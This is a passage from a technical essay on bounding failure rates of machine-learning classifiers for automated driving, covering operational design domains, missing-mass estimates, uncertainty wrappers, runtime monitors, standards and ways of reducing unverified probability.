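Their German stop-sign recogniser can receive inputs from outside its ODD even if the car never leaves Germany. Germany may redesign its stop signs, or new types of buildings and road users may change how the streets look. They therefore treat q as a function of time that can only rise. They estimate it from fleet data on where cars have been, recorded images, and how often traffic signs have changed. These data are usually not enough, so domain experts have to fill the gaps with suitably pessimistic estimates.

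In their example the target is 0.002 and q is 0.0005 at the time in question. The failure rate inside the ODD must then be at most

(0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

An event that affects one input in 2,000 uses up a quarter of the permitted failures. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, at the required 99.99% confidence, this reduces the number of signs the classifier may miss from 148 to about 105.

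Because q grows, the safety claim holds only for a limited time. If q rose by 0.0005 a year from that starting point, a classifier with a proven in-domain rate of 0.0012 would meet the target for only about seven months. After three years, q alone would equal the target.

The required confidence is harder to justify for q than for the test results. Statistics can support a claim about 100,000 labelled images with 99.99% confidence, but few experts could be that sure about future road signs. Because the tests use only images that contain a stop sign, q should be the share of stop signs that cars encounter outside the ODD, which may differ from the share of kilometres they drive there.

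Anyone who takes the formula from the paper should use the version above, because the supposedly simplified version later in the paper gives a failure probability of about 0.9985 with these numbers.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The formula describes average use, but a car on the road needs an estimate for the image in front of it. An uncertainty wrapper, a program around the classifier, provides one by estimating how likely each answer is to be wrong. It treats the classifier as a black box and can use information the classifier never receives, such as the car's position. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes the wrapper's parts.

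A scope model collects data, such as GPS coordinates, that help determine whether the system is inside its operational design domain. A second component uses these data to estimate the probability that the input comes from outside the domain. This component can check fixed boundaries or measure how similar the current data are to those used in development, according to Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*.

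A quality model then measures conditions that make an in-domain input harder to classify, such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree sorts the input by these conditions, for instance by whether it is raining and then by whether the sign is more than 15 metres away, until the input reaches an end point, or leaf. The developers build the tree from one data set. They then run the classifier on a second data set that represents the ODD and count its errors in each leaf. Each leaf's uncertainty is an upper confidence bound on the classifier's error rate in that leaf.

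The leaves divide the ODD much as cells do, but they are far larger. One leaf can hold thousands of different scenes with different correct labels, because it groups inputs by difficulty. Its error rate is an average, so the rate for a clear-weather leaf can be low even if the classifier always fails at one type of junction.

Developers can merge leaves that contain too little data, so no leaf has to stay empty. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built wrappers for classifiers that identify blood cell types. They used a 99% confidence level and removed leaves with fewer than 200 data points, or 50 for some cell types. At that confidence level, a leaf with 200 points and no errors has an upper bound of about 0.023 on its error rate. A bound below 10⁻³ would require about 4,600 points without an error.

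Gerber and colleagues note that the wrapper combines the two estimates. The formula for q suggests how to do it for a single input. If p is the probability that the input comes from outside the ODD and v is the leaf's uncertainty, the answer is wrong with probability at most

p + (1 − p)v

Some invented values for a classifier with a German ODD show how this works:

| Situation | p | v | Combined |
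|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, clear weather | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0021 |
| Munich, heavy rain and a dirty lens | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.0801 |
| Near the French border, clear weather | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0220 |
| GPS position in France, clear weather | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.9900 |

The last row shows why the wrapper needs a scope model. The decision tree sorts an image taken on a sunny day in France into its easiest leaf because there is no rain and the lens is clean. That leaf's value of 0.002 comes from German data, so it is not valid for the French image.

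The scope model is also the part with the least evidence. Jöckel and colleagues left it out because all their samples came from within the intended scope. However, all 100 donors were healthy, and doctors often order blood counts for people who may be ill. Groß and colleagues used German traffic signs and a German ODD, so they had no test images from outside the ODD for a scope model to detect.

Their study does show a problem with combining several images of the same sign. A simple method they call naive fusion multiplies the uncertainties of successive images. They warn that this assumes independent errors. Being outside the ODD, however, affects every image in the same way. If p is 0.5 for each of ten images, the product is about 0.001, so a car with an even chance of being in the wrong country would seem almost certainly right.

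Assuming independence is a problem for the leaves as well. Groß and colleagues made their calibration images from only 392 series of photographs, each showing one sign as a car approached it. They altered each series in 28 ways to add rain, darkness and other defects. A confidence bound that treated all these images as independent would be much too tight.

### Monitors that hand over to a fallback

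A system can use such an estimate to decide when to stop relying on the classifier. A runtime monitor checks every input, and if it raises an alarm, the system ignores the classifier's output and switches to a fallback. In a car, this could mean slowing down, asking a person to take over or stopping in a safe place. ISO 21448 assigns the fallback task to the driver up to Level 2, to a user who is ready to take over at Level 3, and to the system itself from Level 4.

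The monitor leaves a residual, because it will miss some out-of-domain inputs:

residual = q × miss rate × failure rate

With q = 0.003, a miss rate of 10% and a failure rate of 1, the monitor cuts the out-of-domain term by 90%, leaving a residual of 0.0003, which is less than a third of the target. The bound for the whole running example falls only from 0.0169 to 0.0142, because most of the bound comes from unobserved cells inside the ODD.

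The failure rate in this formula applies to the inputs that the monitor misses and may differ from the rate for out-of-domain inputs in general. Missed inputs probably resemble in-domain ones. Some may be harmless, such as a French stop sign that closely resembles a German one, but others may look like a known sign and mean something else. Without labelled examples of missed inputs, the assessor should leave the rate at 1.

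False alarms also matter. Out of a million inputs in the running example, 3,000 come from outside the ODD, and the monitor catches 2,700 of them. If it raises an alarm on 1% of in-domain inputs, that adds 9,970 false alarms, so nearly four out of five alarms are false.

If the fallback goes wrong once in a hundred times, perhaps because a car brakes on a motorway and another runs into it, the total is

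300 + 27 + 100 = 427 failures per million

from missed inputs, correct alarms and false alarms respectively. That is still far below the 3,000 without a monitor. But if the false-alarm rate were 10%, false alarms alone would cause about 1,000 failures per million, which uses up the whole target. The calculation leaves out the errors that the classifier would have made on the in-domain inputs it no longer handles. Some false alarms are therefore useful, especially those triggered by unfamiliar scenes in unobserved cells.

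The effect of the monitor's miss rate also depends on whether it counts individual inputs or whole exits from the ODD. A drive through France produces thousands of images. If the monitor missed a random tenth of them, it would almost certainly raise an alarm within the first few images, and the system could then stay in its fallback. If it instead missed one exit in ten entirely, the classifier would keep running throughout that drive. The residual of 0.0003 applies to the second case, assuming that exits last equally long.

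### Why a measured miss rate may not apply in use

To measure a monitor's miss rate, developers usually choose a set of out-of-domain inputs, such as photographs from another data set, and count how many the monitor detects. The measured rate therefore depends on which inputs they choose.

Suppose a test set has 500 pictures of animals and 500 of foreign road signs. The monitor detects all the animals and misses 100 of the signs, so its miss rate is 10%. On the road, cars encounter foreign signs far more often than animals that fill the camera image. If all real exits from the domain involve foreign signs, the miss rate in use is 20%, and the residual doubles to 0.0006. If most involve a redesigned German sign that the monitor rarely detects, the residual could be close to the full 0.003.

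A larger test set does not solve this. With 100 misses among 1,000 outliers, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.117, but that bound accounts only for sampling error within the chosen mixture of outliers. Nobody knows how that mixture compares with the inputs in real exits from the operational design domain.

Kläs and colleagues conclude that developers cannot establish what share of real exits from the ODD a detector will catch, because they have representative data from inside the ODD but none from outside. Developers can still measure how often a detector raises false alarms and compare detectors on the same outliers. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence and consider it questionable to give them credit in a numerical argument.

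They make an exception for simple checks with a measurable effect. In their example, half of all out-of-scope cases occur because the car is outside Germany, and a GPS check detects 99% of these. The check therefore catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases and lowers the out-of-scope term from 0.0005 to about 0.00025. Nearly all the remaining cases have causes that GPS cannot detect, such as redesigned signs.

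Real exits from fleet records would be better evidence than chosen outliers, but they are scarce. If the 10,000 in-domain inputs of the running example came from ordinary use, about 30 out-of-domain inputs were collected with them. Suppose the monitor missed three of these. The estimated miss rate is then 10%, with a 95% upper bound of about 24%, so the residual could be as high as 0.0007. This bound assumes that the 30 inputs came from separate exits, rather than from one trip to France.

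### What standards and guidance require

ISO 21448 treats leaving the operational design domain (ODD) as a possible cause of hazardous behaviour and calls for a response to it. A driver who switches the system on outside the ODD is misusing it, even if the car has a locator meant to prevent this. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so manufacturers cannot dismiss such cases as the driver's fault. A separate clause on unknown hazardous scenarios calls for test results and an evaluation of the remaining risk.

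The definitions in ISO 21448 do not set numerical values. An acceptance criterion may be qualitative or quantitative, and the examples use placeholders, such as one accident per "X km" or an endurance run of "Y" hours. The manufacturer has to choose and justify these values.

In December 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles (ISO, 2024). It describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. ISO's summary gives no maximum failure rate and does not mention the ODD. ISO lists both documents as due for revision.

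Aviation guidance is more explicit about monitoring. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2024) asks applicants to define the ODD parameters for the machine-learning component, including details such as image brightness and blur from vibration. Applicants must also set requirements for monitoring the ODD and for detecting inputs that differ from the training data. Both checks are necessary because a foreign road sign outside the ODD may look like the training data, while a snowy junction inside the ODD may not resemble anything in it.

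EASA also distinguishes between the operating conditions of the whole system and the ODD of the component, which may be narrower. A system could be approved for weather that its classifier was not designed for. The classifier would then receive out-of-domain inputs during normal operation, and q would result from the design.

These objectives do not set a limit for q or a minimum detection rate. The concept paper is preparation for later rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. For now, an assessor who needs either number has to derive it from the acceptable risk for the particular system.

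### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless car operated by Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published from Waymo's account. Traffic Technology Today reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas, and that recovering it took four days. Nobody was hurt.

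Waymo restricted its service the same day. It changed its maps and added weather controls to keep cars away from areas where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. It later recalled the driving system in all 3,791 affected vehicles, and was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

In the report, Waymo describes these restrictions as a change that excludes additional conditions from the system's approved scope of operation. It made that change only after the incident. In a cell-based account, a flooded fast road would therefore have counted toward the in-domain probability on the morning of 20 April and toward q by the end of the day, even though the car's software was the same. An assessor who compares conditional failure rates from before and after such a change has to account for the later rate no longer including the floods.

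The incident also shows that a monitor must do more than detect a dangerous condition. The car detected the water but did not stop, and a test that counted only detections would have recorded a success. The miss rate in the residual should therefore include every case in which the system does not reach its fallback in time, even if its sensors detected the problem.

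## How far the assumed rate decides the final figure

The formula for λ contains two rates that nobody has measured: λ_u for unobserved cells and λ_q for inputs from outside the ODD. Every other quantity in the running example has a value, so an assessor can calculate how much these two matter. With q = 0.003, u = 0.012 and λ_s = 0.002, the formula becomes

λ = 0.0030 λ_q + 0.0120 λ_u + 0.0020

The last term comes from the evaluated cells, which receive 98.5% of the inputs.

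| λ_u | λ_q | Total λ | Share of the total due to assumed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0169 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0110 | 82% |
| 0.05 (from cells hit once) | 1 | 0.0056 | 65% |
| 0.002 (evaluated average) | 1 | 0.0050 | 61% |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0020 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0% |

The highest total is more than eight times the lowest, although the classifier and its test results are the same in every row. The total drops most when a rate based on evidence replaces the assumption that the classifier always fails in unobserved cells. Six errors in 120 inputs are compatible with a λ_u anywhere from 0.02 to 0.11, but over that range the total only moves from 0.0052 to 0.0063. Those 120 labels therefore remove most of the uncertainty about how much unobserved cells add to the total. The largest remaining assumption is λ_q, which adds 0.0030.

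The last column can be misleading. In the fifth row, assumed rates account for only 1.5% of the total because the assessor assumed a low rate. But 1.5% of inputs are still unverified, as in the first row, so the total could be too low by almost 0.015.

### When the assumption changes the decision

Every total in the table exceeds the target of 10⁻³, by a factor of 2 to 17. The evaluated cells alone exceed the target, so the assessor should reject this classifier however it performs on the unverified inputs.

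Suppose retraining cuts λ_s to 0.0002. The total then lies between 0.0002 and 0.0152, and the assumed rates decide whether the classifier passes. If the same rate r applies to all unverified inputs, the classifier just meets the target when

r = (0.001 − 0.000197)/0.01496 ≈ 0.054

To approve the classifier, the assessor would need evidence that it misclassifies at most about one in 19 unverified inputs. I find this break-even rate more useful than an argument about the right default, because people can label some unverified inputs and check whether the classifier meets it.

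### What the total responds to

Differentiating the formula shows how fast λ changes with each quantity:

∂λ/∂λ_u = (1 − q)u ≈ 0.012

∂λ/∂λ_q = q = 0.003

∂λ/∂λ_s = (1 − q)(1 − u) ≈ 0.985

∂λ/∂u = (1 − q)(λ_u − λ_s)

Raising λ_u by 0.1 therefore adds 0.0012 to the total, which is more than the whole target.

The missing mass u affects λ only to the extent that λ_u differs from λ_s. If the assessor sets them equal, u drops out of the formula, so an error in u has no effect on λ. Under the worst-case default, λ_u − λ_s is 0.998, so an error in u changes λ by almost the same amount.

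The assumed rates also determine which improvement lowers the total most:

| Change | λ_u = 1, λ_q = 1 | λ_u = 0.05, λ_q = 1 | λ_u = λ_s, λ_q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the classifier's measured failure rate | −6% | −18% | −20% |
| Halve the missing mass | −35% | −5% | 0% |
| Halve the out-of-domain share | −9% | −27% | −30% |

An assessor who counts all unverified inputs as failures would spend the next budget on collecting data. If the assessor has labelled the cells hit once, the money would be better spent on keeping the system inside its operational design domain (ODD) or improving the classifier.

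The worst-case default also means that no classifier can be shown to fail at a rate below the unverified mass. In the running example, even a perfect classifier, with λ_s = 0, would get a total of 0.0150. To claim 10⁻³, the assessor first has to bring the unverified mass below 10⁻³.

This floor depends on the grid as well as the data. Halving the side of every cell raised the estimated missing mass in the running example from 0.012 to about 0.018. If λ_s stays the same, the floor rises to 0.0209 and the total to 0.0229. Two assessors with the same classifier and data could therefore publish totals that differ by a third because they chose different cell sizes.

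### Published results with a different default

The same arithmetic works for published results. If a published figure λ holds for the verified inputs and a share V of the profile is unverified, the worst-case total is (1 − V)λ + V. The table below applies this formula with V = 1% to three results from *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The recalculated values do not appear in the paper.

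| Data set | Published λ | With 1% of the profile counted as failing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.0049 | 0.0148 | 3.0 |
| MNIST | 0.037 | 0.046 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.234 | 0.242 | 1.03 |

The better the classifier, the more the default matters. A classifier with a measured rate of 10⁻³ would come out eleven times worse.

For the Siemens data, the 1% is hypothetical because Zhao and colleagues do not report how many cells were empty. An unverified share of only half a percent would double their figure.

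The true share could be much larger. If the width setting of the density estimate is in the same units as the inputs, no cell can weigh more than 0.000064, so the observed cells could hold 99% of the estimated profile only if there were more than 10,000 of them.

For the image data, the paper does not report how much of the profile the tested cells cover. If the published figures already count the untested part as failures, coverage must be at least 96.3% for MNIST, as calculated earlier, and at least 76.6% for the 23,000 cells tested on CIFAR-10. At the 99% coverage that the paper suggests, the failure rates in the tested cells would then be 0.027 for MNIST and 0.227 for CIFAR-10.

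For CIFAR-10, coverage of 76.6% seems unlikely. The cells divide a compressed space in which a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, describes each image with 16 numbers. Such networks are trained to make these numbers roughly follow a standard normal distribution. If the profile followed that distribution exactly, the 23,000 most probable cells, each with a side of 0.125, would together hold about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the total probability.

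At the other extreme, each of the 60,000 images might have its own cell, with equal weight. The tested cells would then hold 38% of the weight. The published figure of 0.234 is therefore probably based on giving untested cells the average rate of the tested ones. Counting untested cells as failures would raise the figure to at least 0.71, even with 38% coverage.

The MNIST figure is harder to interpret because the tested cells could have held almost any share of the probability under the estimated profile. A standard normal profile in eight dimensions would give them about a millionth of the probability, and their weights would differ by no more than about 7%. But weights that similar could not make the weighted failure rate (0.037) about a third of the unweighted rate (0.107), so the estimated profile must have been much more uneven.

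A later result for MNIST suggests that unobserved cells made a large difference. Dong and colleagues report a pmi of 0.000474 for a classifier with the same training and test errors as the earlier one. This is 77 times lower than the earlier pmi of 0.0365 and 50 times lower than the classifier's test error of 0.0235. Retraining the classifier on deliberately altered images lowered their estimate by a factor of only 2.7.

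MNIST has only 70,000 images, so at least 100,000 of the 170,000 cells in the earlier study contained no image. The later method tests only regions around images. For CIFAR-10, where all 23,000 cells could have contained images, the figure rose from 0.234 to 0.315 rather than falling. One would expect this pattern if unobserved cells contributed most of the earlier MNIST figure. However, the two methods also select and weight their regions differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unobserved cells.

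### Why the published confidence bounds are so narrow

For the Siemens data, the published 97.5% upper bound is 0.000008 (0.16%) above the estimate of 0.004891. Counting 1% of the profile as failing raises the estimate by about 0.00995, to 0.0148, an increase more than 1,200 times as large as that gap. A literal reading of the printed variance gives a wider bound of 0.0088, which is still well below 0.0148.

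The gap is so small because the formula treats the errors in the cells' estimates as independent. Suppose there are 62,500 equally probable cells, and each estimated failure rate has a standard error of 0.01. Independent errors mostly cancel out, so the standard error of the total is

0.01/√62,500 = 0.00004

If a shared false assumption instead makes every cell's estimate wrong by 0.01 in the same direction, the total is also wrong by 0.01, however many cells there are.

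Self-labelling makes this worse because an unobserved cell where the classifier always gives the same wrong answer gets a failure rate and a variance of zero. A whole region of such cells could therefore exist without widening the published bound.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in their method for images, where the way they construct the pool of regions can introduce errors that their variance does not cover. They recommend checking the pool and rebuilding it if necessary, but rebuilding it from the same images would not add any unobserved cells.

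Larger test campaigns have the same limit. Zhao notes that more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not correct an unrepresentative profile, and that reweighting the results cannot replace observations from regions the tests excluded.

### Published sensitivity analyses

Several papers examine how much a reliability claim depends on its assumptions. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) includes this analysis in routine testing, using a process based on the software-reliability standard IEEE 1633. Testers identify the parts of the operational profile that are most sensitive to change, then allocate additional tests to limit the risk.

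*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* ends its workflow with a sensitivity analysis. If the conclusion stays the same over a range of values for a parameter, assessors don't need to agree on the exact value. The paper also quantifies the earlier example of a monitor that fails once. If the failure comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications, an assessor who knows the failure's type and has set a minimum rate for each type needs about 10¹³ further correct classifications to return to 95% confidence. An assessor who ignores the type needs about a thousandth as many.

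The same paper varies the assumption that successive outcomes are independent. Given any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first as failure-free results accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A classifier that fails independently on one input in 10,000 has only about a 0.005% chance of getting through 100,000 inputs without a failure, while a worse classifier whose failures come in rare clusters could easily do so. Under the least favourable prior, a long enough run without failures therefore makes the worse classifier more probable.

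Even the rate in evaluated cells depends on how inputs are assumed to be distributed within each cell. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual fixed distribution with the least favourable one found in a permitted set. On three collections of photographs, this produced lower robustness estimates than commonly used distributions did. If any distribution is permitted, a single misclassified point in a cell makes the worst-case failure rate 1, because the least favourable distribution puts all its probability on that point.

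The effect may be modest with reasonable restrictions. If inputs in the running example land on the failing parts of cells twice as often as they would if spread evenly, λ_s rises from 0.002 to 0.004 and the worst-case total rises from 0.0169 to 0.0189. The search by Wang and colleagues considers only mixtures of a limited number of bell curves, so it may miss the worst distribution and still produce an optimistic estimate.

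Dong and colleagues vary the size of the tested regions for CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The estimated failure rate rises with region size. Tunctürk and colleagues vary the operational profile, which widens their interval for a system of three language models by almost half.

None of these analyses varies the failure rate assumed for cells without data. Zhao and colleagues come closest. They offer both a worst-case rate and an average for untested cells, but publish only one figure for each data set, although calculating the other would have taken one line of arithmetic.

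### What to report

An assessor can put the necessary information in a short table. For the running example under the worst-case default, it would look like this:

| Part of the inputs | Share of inputs | Failure rate used | Basis | Possible contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated cells | 98.5% | 0.002 | Measured | 0.0020 |
| Unobserved cells | 1.2% | 1 | Assumed | 0 to 0.0120 |
| Observed but untested cells | 0% | None | None needed | 0 |
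| Outside the ODD | 0.3% | 1 | Assumed | 0 to 0.0030 |
| Total | 100% | | 88% of λ from assumed rates | 0.0020 to 0.0169 |

The row for untested cells should stay in the table even when its value is zero, so that readers can tell the assessor considered those cells. The cell size should appear next to the table, along with the break-even rate if the target lies inside the interval.

The assessor should report sampling error separately, because the interval from 0.0020 to 0.0169 is calculated as if the shares and the measured rate were exact. Using the 95% upper bound of 0.015 on the missing mass raises the upper end to 0.020. The assessor should also say that the new upper end allows for uncertainty about the missing mass but not about q, λ_s or the labels. Zhao likewise asks for every bound to be reported with its confidence level and the uncertainties it includes.

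A single row for all evaluated cells can still hide thin evidence about particular conditions. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) proposes reporting results separately for risky conditions such as darkness or partly hidden pedestrians. The report keeps the measured result for each condition and adds a warning where the evidence is weak.

In Hüger's trial on 1,000 frames of urban driving, the automatic tags marked only two frames as night scenes. Even if the pedestrian detector had made no mistakes in either, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at night would still have been 0.78. Reporting "no errors at night" without the number of frames would therefore mislead readers.

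Results from deliberately difficult tests should not go into the λ_s row. Hüger compared 200 randomly chosen frames with 200 chosen for their risk. Frames with a missed pedestrian in a risky condition made up 34.0% of the random set and 98.5% of the selected one. Hüger points out that neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use.

Most of the difference comes from how the measure works. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames showed any of the risky conditions, so a random sample would be unlikely to score much above 37%, even if the detector missed someone in all 366.

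Zhao gives the example of a customer-support system with an estimated failure probability of 1.8%, an upper bound of 2.9% and a limit of 2.5%. The evidence does not support accepting the system, but it does not prove that the system exceeds the limit either. The same is true of the retrained classifier, whose interval of 0.0002 to 0.0152 includes the claimed 10⁻³. An assessor should report that the evidence does not support the claim, rather than pick a number from the middle of the interval.

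## Reducing unverified probability and revising the figure in use

When the evidence does not support a claim, the assessor can try to get better evidence. In the running example, unobserved cells account for about 0.012 of the unverified mass of 0.0150, and inputs from outside the ODD account for the rest. Suppose the assessor wants to reduce the missing mass, the part from unobserved cells, to 0.0005, half the target of 10⁻³. Several measures would lower the calculated figure, but some can do so without anyone learning more about the classifier.

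### Collecting more random data

The simplest measure is to record more inputs from ordinary use. If the distribution has the kind of heavy tail that Ben-Hamou and colleagues assume, the missing mass falls roughly in proportion to n^−(1−α), where the tail index α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it by a factor of 24 takes about 24² = 576 times as much data, or 5.76 million inputs.

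The answer depends heavily on α:

| α | Data needed, relative to now | Total inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 37 times | 370,000 |
| 0.33 | 118 times | 1.2 million |
| 0.5 | 576 times | 5.76 million |
| 0.75 | 331,776 times | 3.3 billion |

If the 10,000 inputs occupy 1,000 cells and 120 of those cells are hit exactly once, the estimate of α is 120/1,000 = 0.12. The same theory predicts that the number of cells hit exactly twice, divided by the number hit exactly once, is about (1 − α)/2. If 40 cells are hit exactly twice, this ratio is 40/120 = 1/3, which gives an α of about 1/3. The difference between the two estimates suggests that the assumed tail does not fit the data well.

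Favaro and Naulet (2021) warn in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* that data can easily refute a power law but never confirm it with certainty, so even a good fit would leave the tail uncertain. Without an assumption about the tail, the number of new cells is predictable only for new samples up to about log n times the size of the first (*Estimating the number of unseen species*, 2015). For a first sample of 10,000 inputs, the limit is about 9 times its size. A plan based on 576 times the data therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed tail.

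If the plan works, the worst-case total falls from 0.0169 to 0.0055. It still exceeds the target because out-of-domain inputs contribute 0.003 and the evaluated cells contribute 0.002. Most of the work is recording and sorting images. With α = 0.5, observed cells would increase from 240 to 5,760, so people would have to label only about 5,500 of the 5.75 million images, one for each new cell.

A developer can abuse this measure by driving a test car around the same block for months. The share of inputs that are alone in their cell soon approaches zero, but it was measured on that block and not on the roads where customers drive.

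### Labelling and targeted collection

Labelling rare inputs takes much less effort than collecting more inputs. If people label the 60 of 5,000 fresh inputs that fell outside the observed cells and find no errors, the total is at most about 0.0056 with 95% confidence, almost the same as after collecting 5.76 million inputs.

When the budget does not stretch to every rare condition, the assessor can rank them by multiplying each one's share of inputs by the remaining uncertainty about its failure rate. In this invented ranking, half of the 60 unfamiliar inputs showed snow:

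| Condition | Share of inputs | Possible failure rate | Share × width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, in unobserved cells | 0.006 | 0 to 1 | 0.0060 |
| Low sun, 100 tests without a failure | 0.05 | 0 to 0.03 | 0.0015 |
| Temporary lights at roadworks, untested | 0.001 | 0 to 1 | 0.0010 |
| Clear daylight, thoroughly tested | 0.60 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.0006 |

Snow scenes are the first priority for collection, although low sun is eight times as common. Costs can change this order. For example, if a snow scene costs ten times as much to collect as a low-sun scene, collecting low-sun scenes first is a better use of money.

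The harm an error would do can also guide which states to cover first. *Blind-Spot Mass* includes a version of its measure that weights the probability of each poorly covered state by the harm an error there would cause. Hüger converts written safety concerns into search criteria for an existing pool of images. This finds neglected images quickly, but it cannot find conditions that nobody has photographed.

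The Good–Turing estimate assumes random sampling, so counting targeted images as random inputs makes it invalid. Suppose the developers add 2,000 snow images to the 10,000 random inputs. If the images fill 40 new cells with 50 images each, the estimate becomes 120/12,000 = 0.010. If each image falls in a different new cell, the estimate becomes 2,120/12,000 = 0.177. The result depends on how the photographer worked, regardless of how often drivers meet snow.

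The estimate is also easy to manipulate. The developers could take a second photograph of each of the 120 scenes that are alone in their cells. No cell would then contain exactly one input, so the estimated missing mass would be zero, even though the new photographs covered no new cells.

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) applies species statistics to fuzzing and assumes that the chance of generating each kind of input stays roughly constant. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption because they use the results so far to choose the next inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for random inputs substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who trusts them may stop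 a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the allowed risk.

Targeted data can still reduce the missing mass, but the assessor must measure the reduction separately. The assessor adds the new cells to the list of observed cells and counts how many fresh random inputs fall outside it. If the snow images cover the cells of 20 of the 60 unfamiliar inputs, the estimate falls to 40/5,000 = 0.008. The developers must not have seen those 5,000 inputs when they chose what to photograph. Otherwise they could have photographed exactly the 60 missing scenes and brought the count to zero.

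### Making the cells larger

Merging cells lowers the missing mass without any new data or tests. If the assessor doubles the side of every cell and half of the 120 isolated inputs then share a cell with another input, the estimate of the missing mass falls to 0.006 and the worst-case total to 0.0110.

Merging cells can make the estimated failure rate too high or too low, because one label may no longer be correct throughout a cell. Suppose a merged cell is 70% red and 30% green, and its only data point is red, so the whole cell is labelled red. A perfect classifier would get a failure rate of 0.3 there, while a classifier that answers red everywhere would get zero.

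The cells used for the Siemens data can hardly be widened, because they are already nearly as wide as the smallest distance between red and green points. *Blind-Spot Mass* notes that merging states gives only a lower bound on how much of the true, finer state space lacks support.

Cells can legitimately be merged if the system removes the difference between them. For example, software in a wearable sensor could correct for the sensor's tilt before the classifier receives the signal. Recordings that differ only in tilt then become the same input, so they belong in the same cell. The assessor has to check that the correction works, because merging the cells is not justified if the classifier still reacts to tilt.

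### Narrowing the ODD

A manufacturer can also exclude a difficult condition from the ODD. Suppose snow makes up 1% of in-domain inputs in the running example, with 0.6% in unobserved cells and 0.4% in evaluated ones. Excluding snow lowers the missing mass u from 0.012 to about 0.006 and raises the out-of-domain share q from 0.003 to about 0.013.

| | Worst-case rate inside the ODD | Worst-case rate over all use |
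|---|---|---|
| Snow included | 0.0140 | 0.0169 |
| Snow excluded on paper | 0.0080 | 0.0209 |
| Snow excluded, with 95% of snow inputs prevented | 0.0080 | 0.0116 |

The exclusion improves the conditional claim in either case. But an exclusion stated only in the manual worsens the bound over all use, because the evaluated snow cells now count as failing too. In this example, the overall bound improves only if the restriction prevents at least 41% of snow inputs.

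Enforcement could mean that the vehicle does not start a journey when snow is forecast. Developers can estimate the effect of such a rule in advance, as they can with the GPS check that Kläs and colleagues accept. The rule makes the product less useful, and it may also cause accidents when a vehicle has to stop because snow begins halfway through a journey.

An extreme version of this measure defines the ODD as "conditions represented in the test data". This makes the missing mass zero by definition and moves all of it to q, but drivers could not tell from such a definition whether the system was safe to switch on.

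### Arguing that cells cannot occur

Most unobserved cells in an image problem will never receive an input, so an assessor may want to exclude some of them from the unverified probability. Whether this is right depends on how the assessor estimated that probability.

Setting the probability of impossible cells to zero makes sense with kernel density estimation, which spreads some probability over them. Suppose the density estimate gives 70% of the probability to evaluated cells, 25% to cells that a sound physical argument rules out, and 5% to the remaining unobserved cells. The assessor can set the 25% to zero, but then has to rescale the rest to add up to 1. The unverified share becomes 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%, rather than 5%.

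The same argument does not justify lowering the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, because impossible cells never contributed to it. If an assessor argues that 90% of the unobserved cells are impossible and cuts the estimate from 0.012 to 0.0012, the probability removed belongs to cells that can occur.

An exclusion needs evidence other than the absence of data. A physical reason might be that a traffic light's controller cannot switch on red and green together. But low sun can make an unlit lamp look lit, a reflection can add a second light, and a damaged camera can send images that depict nothing. The argument for the exclusion must cover these cases as well as normal operation.

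Fresh data can test the argument if the assessor lists the supposedly impossible cells first. A single new input in one of these cells shows that the argument is wrong. If none of 5,000 independent new inputs falls in them, their total probability is below about 0.0006 with 95% confidence. The assessor can then defensibly add 0.0006 to the total, although the result doesn't prove the cells are impossible.

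### Filling cells with simulated or generated data

A simulator can produce scenes that are rare or dangerous on real roads and automatically give them the correct labels. Dong and colleagues consider simulation arguably necessary, provided that developers can justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios, and do at least some real-world testing to validate it. They tested an underwater robot in a simulated tank with six kinds of object and planned a study in a physical tank with waves and changing light.

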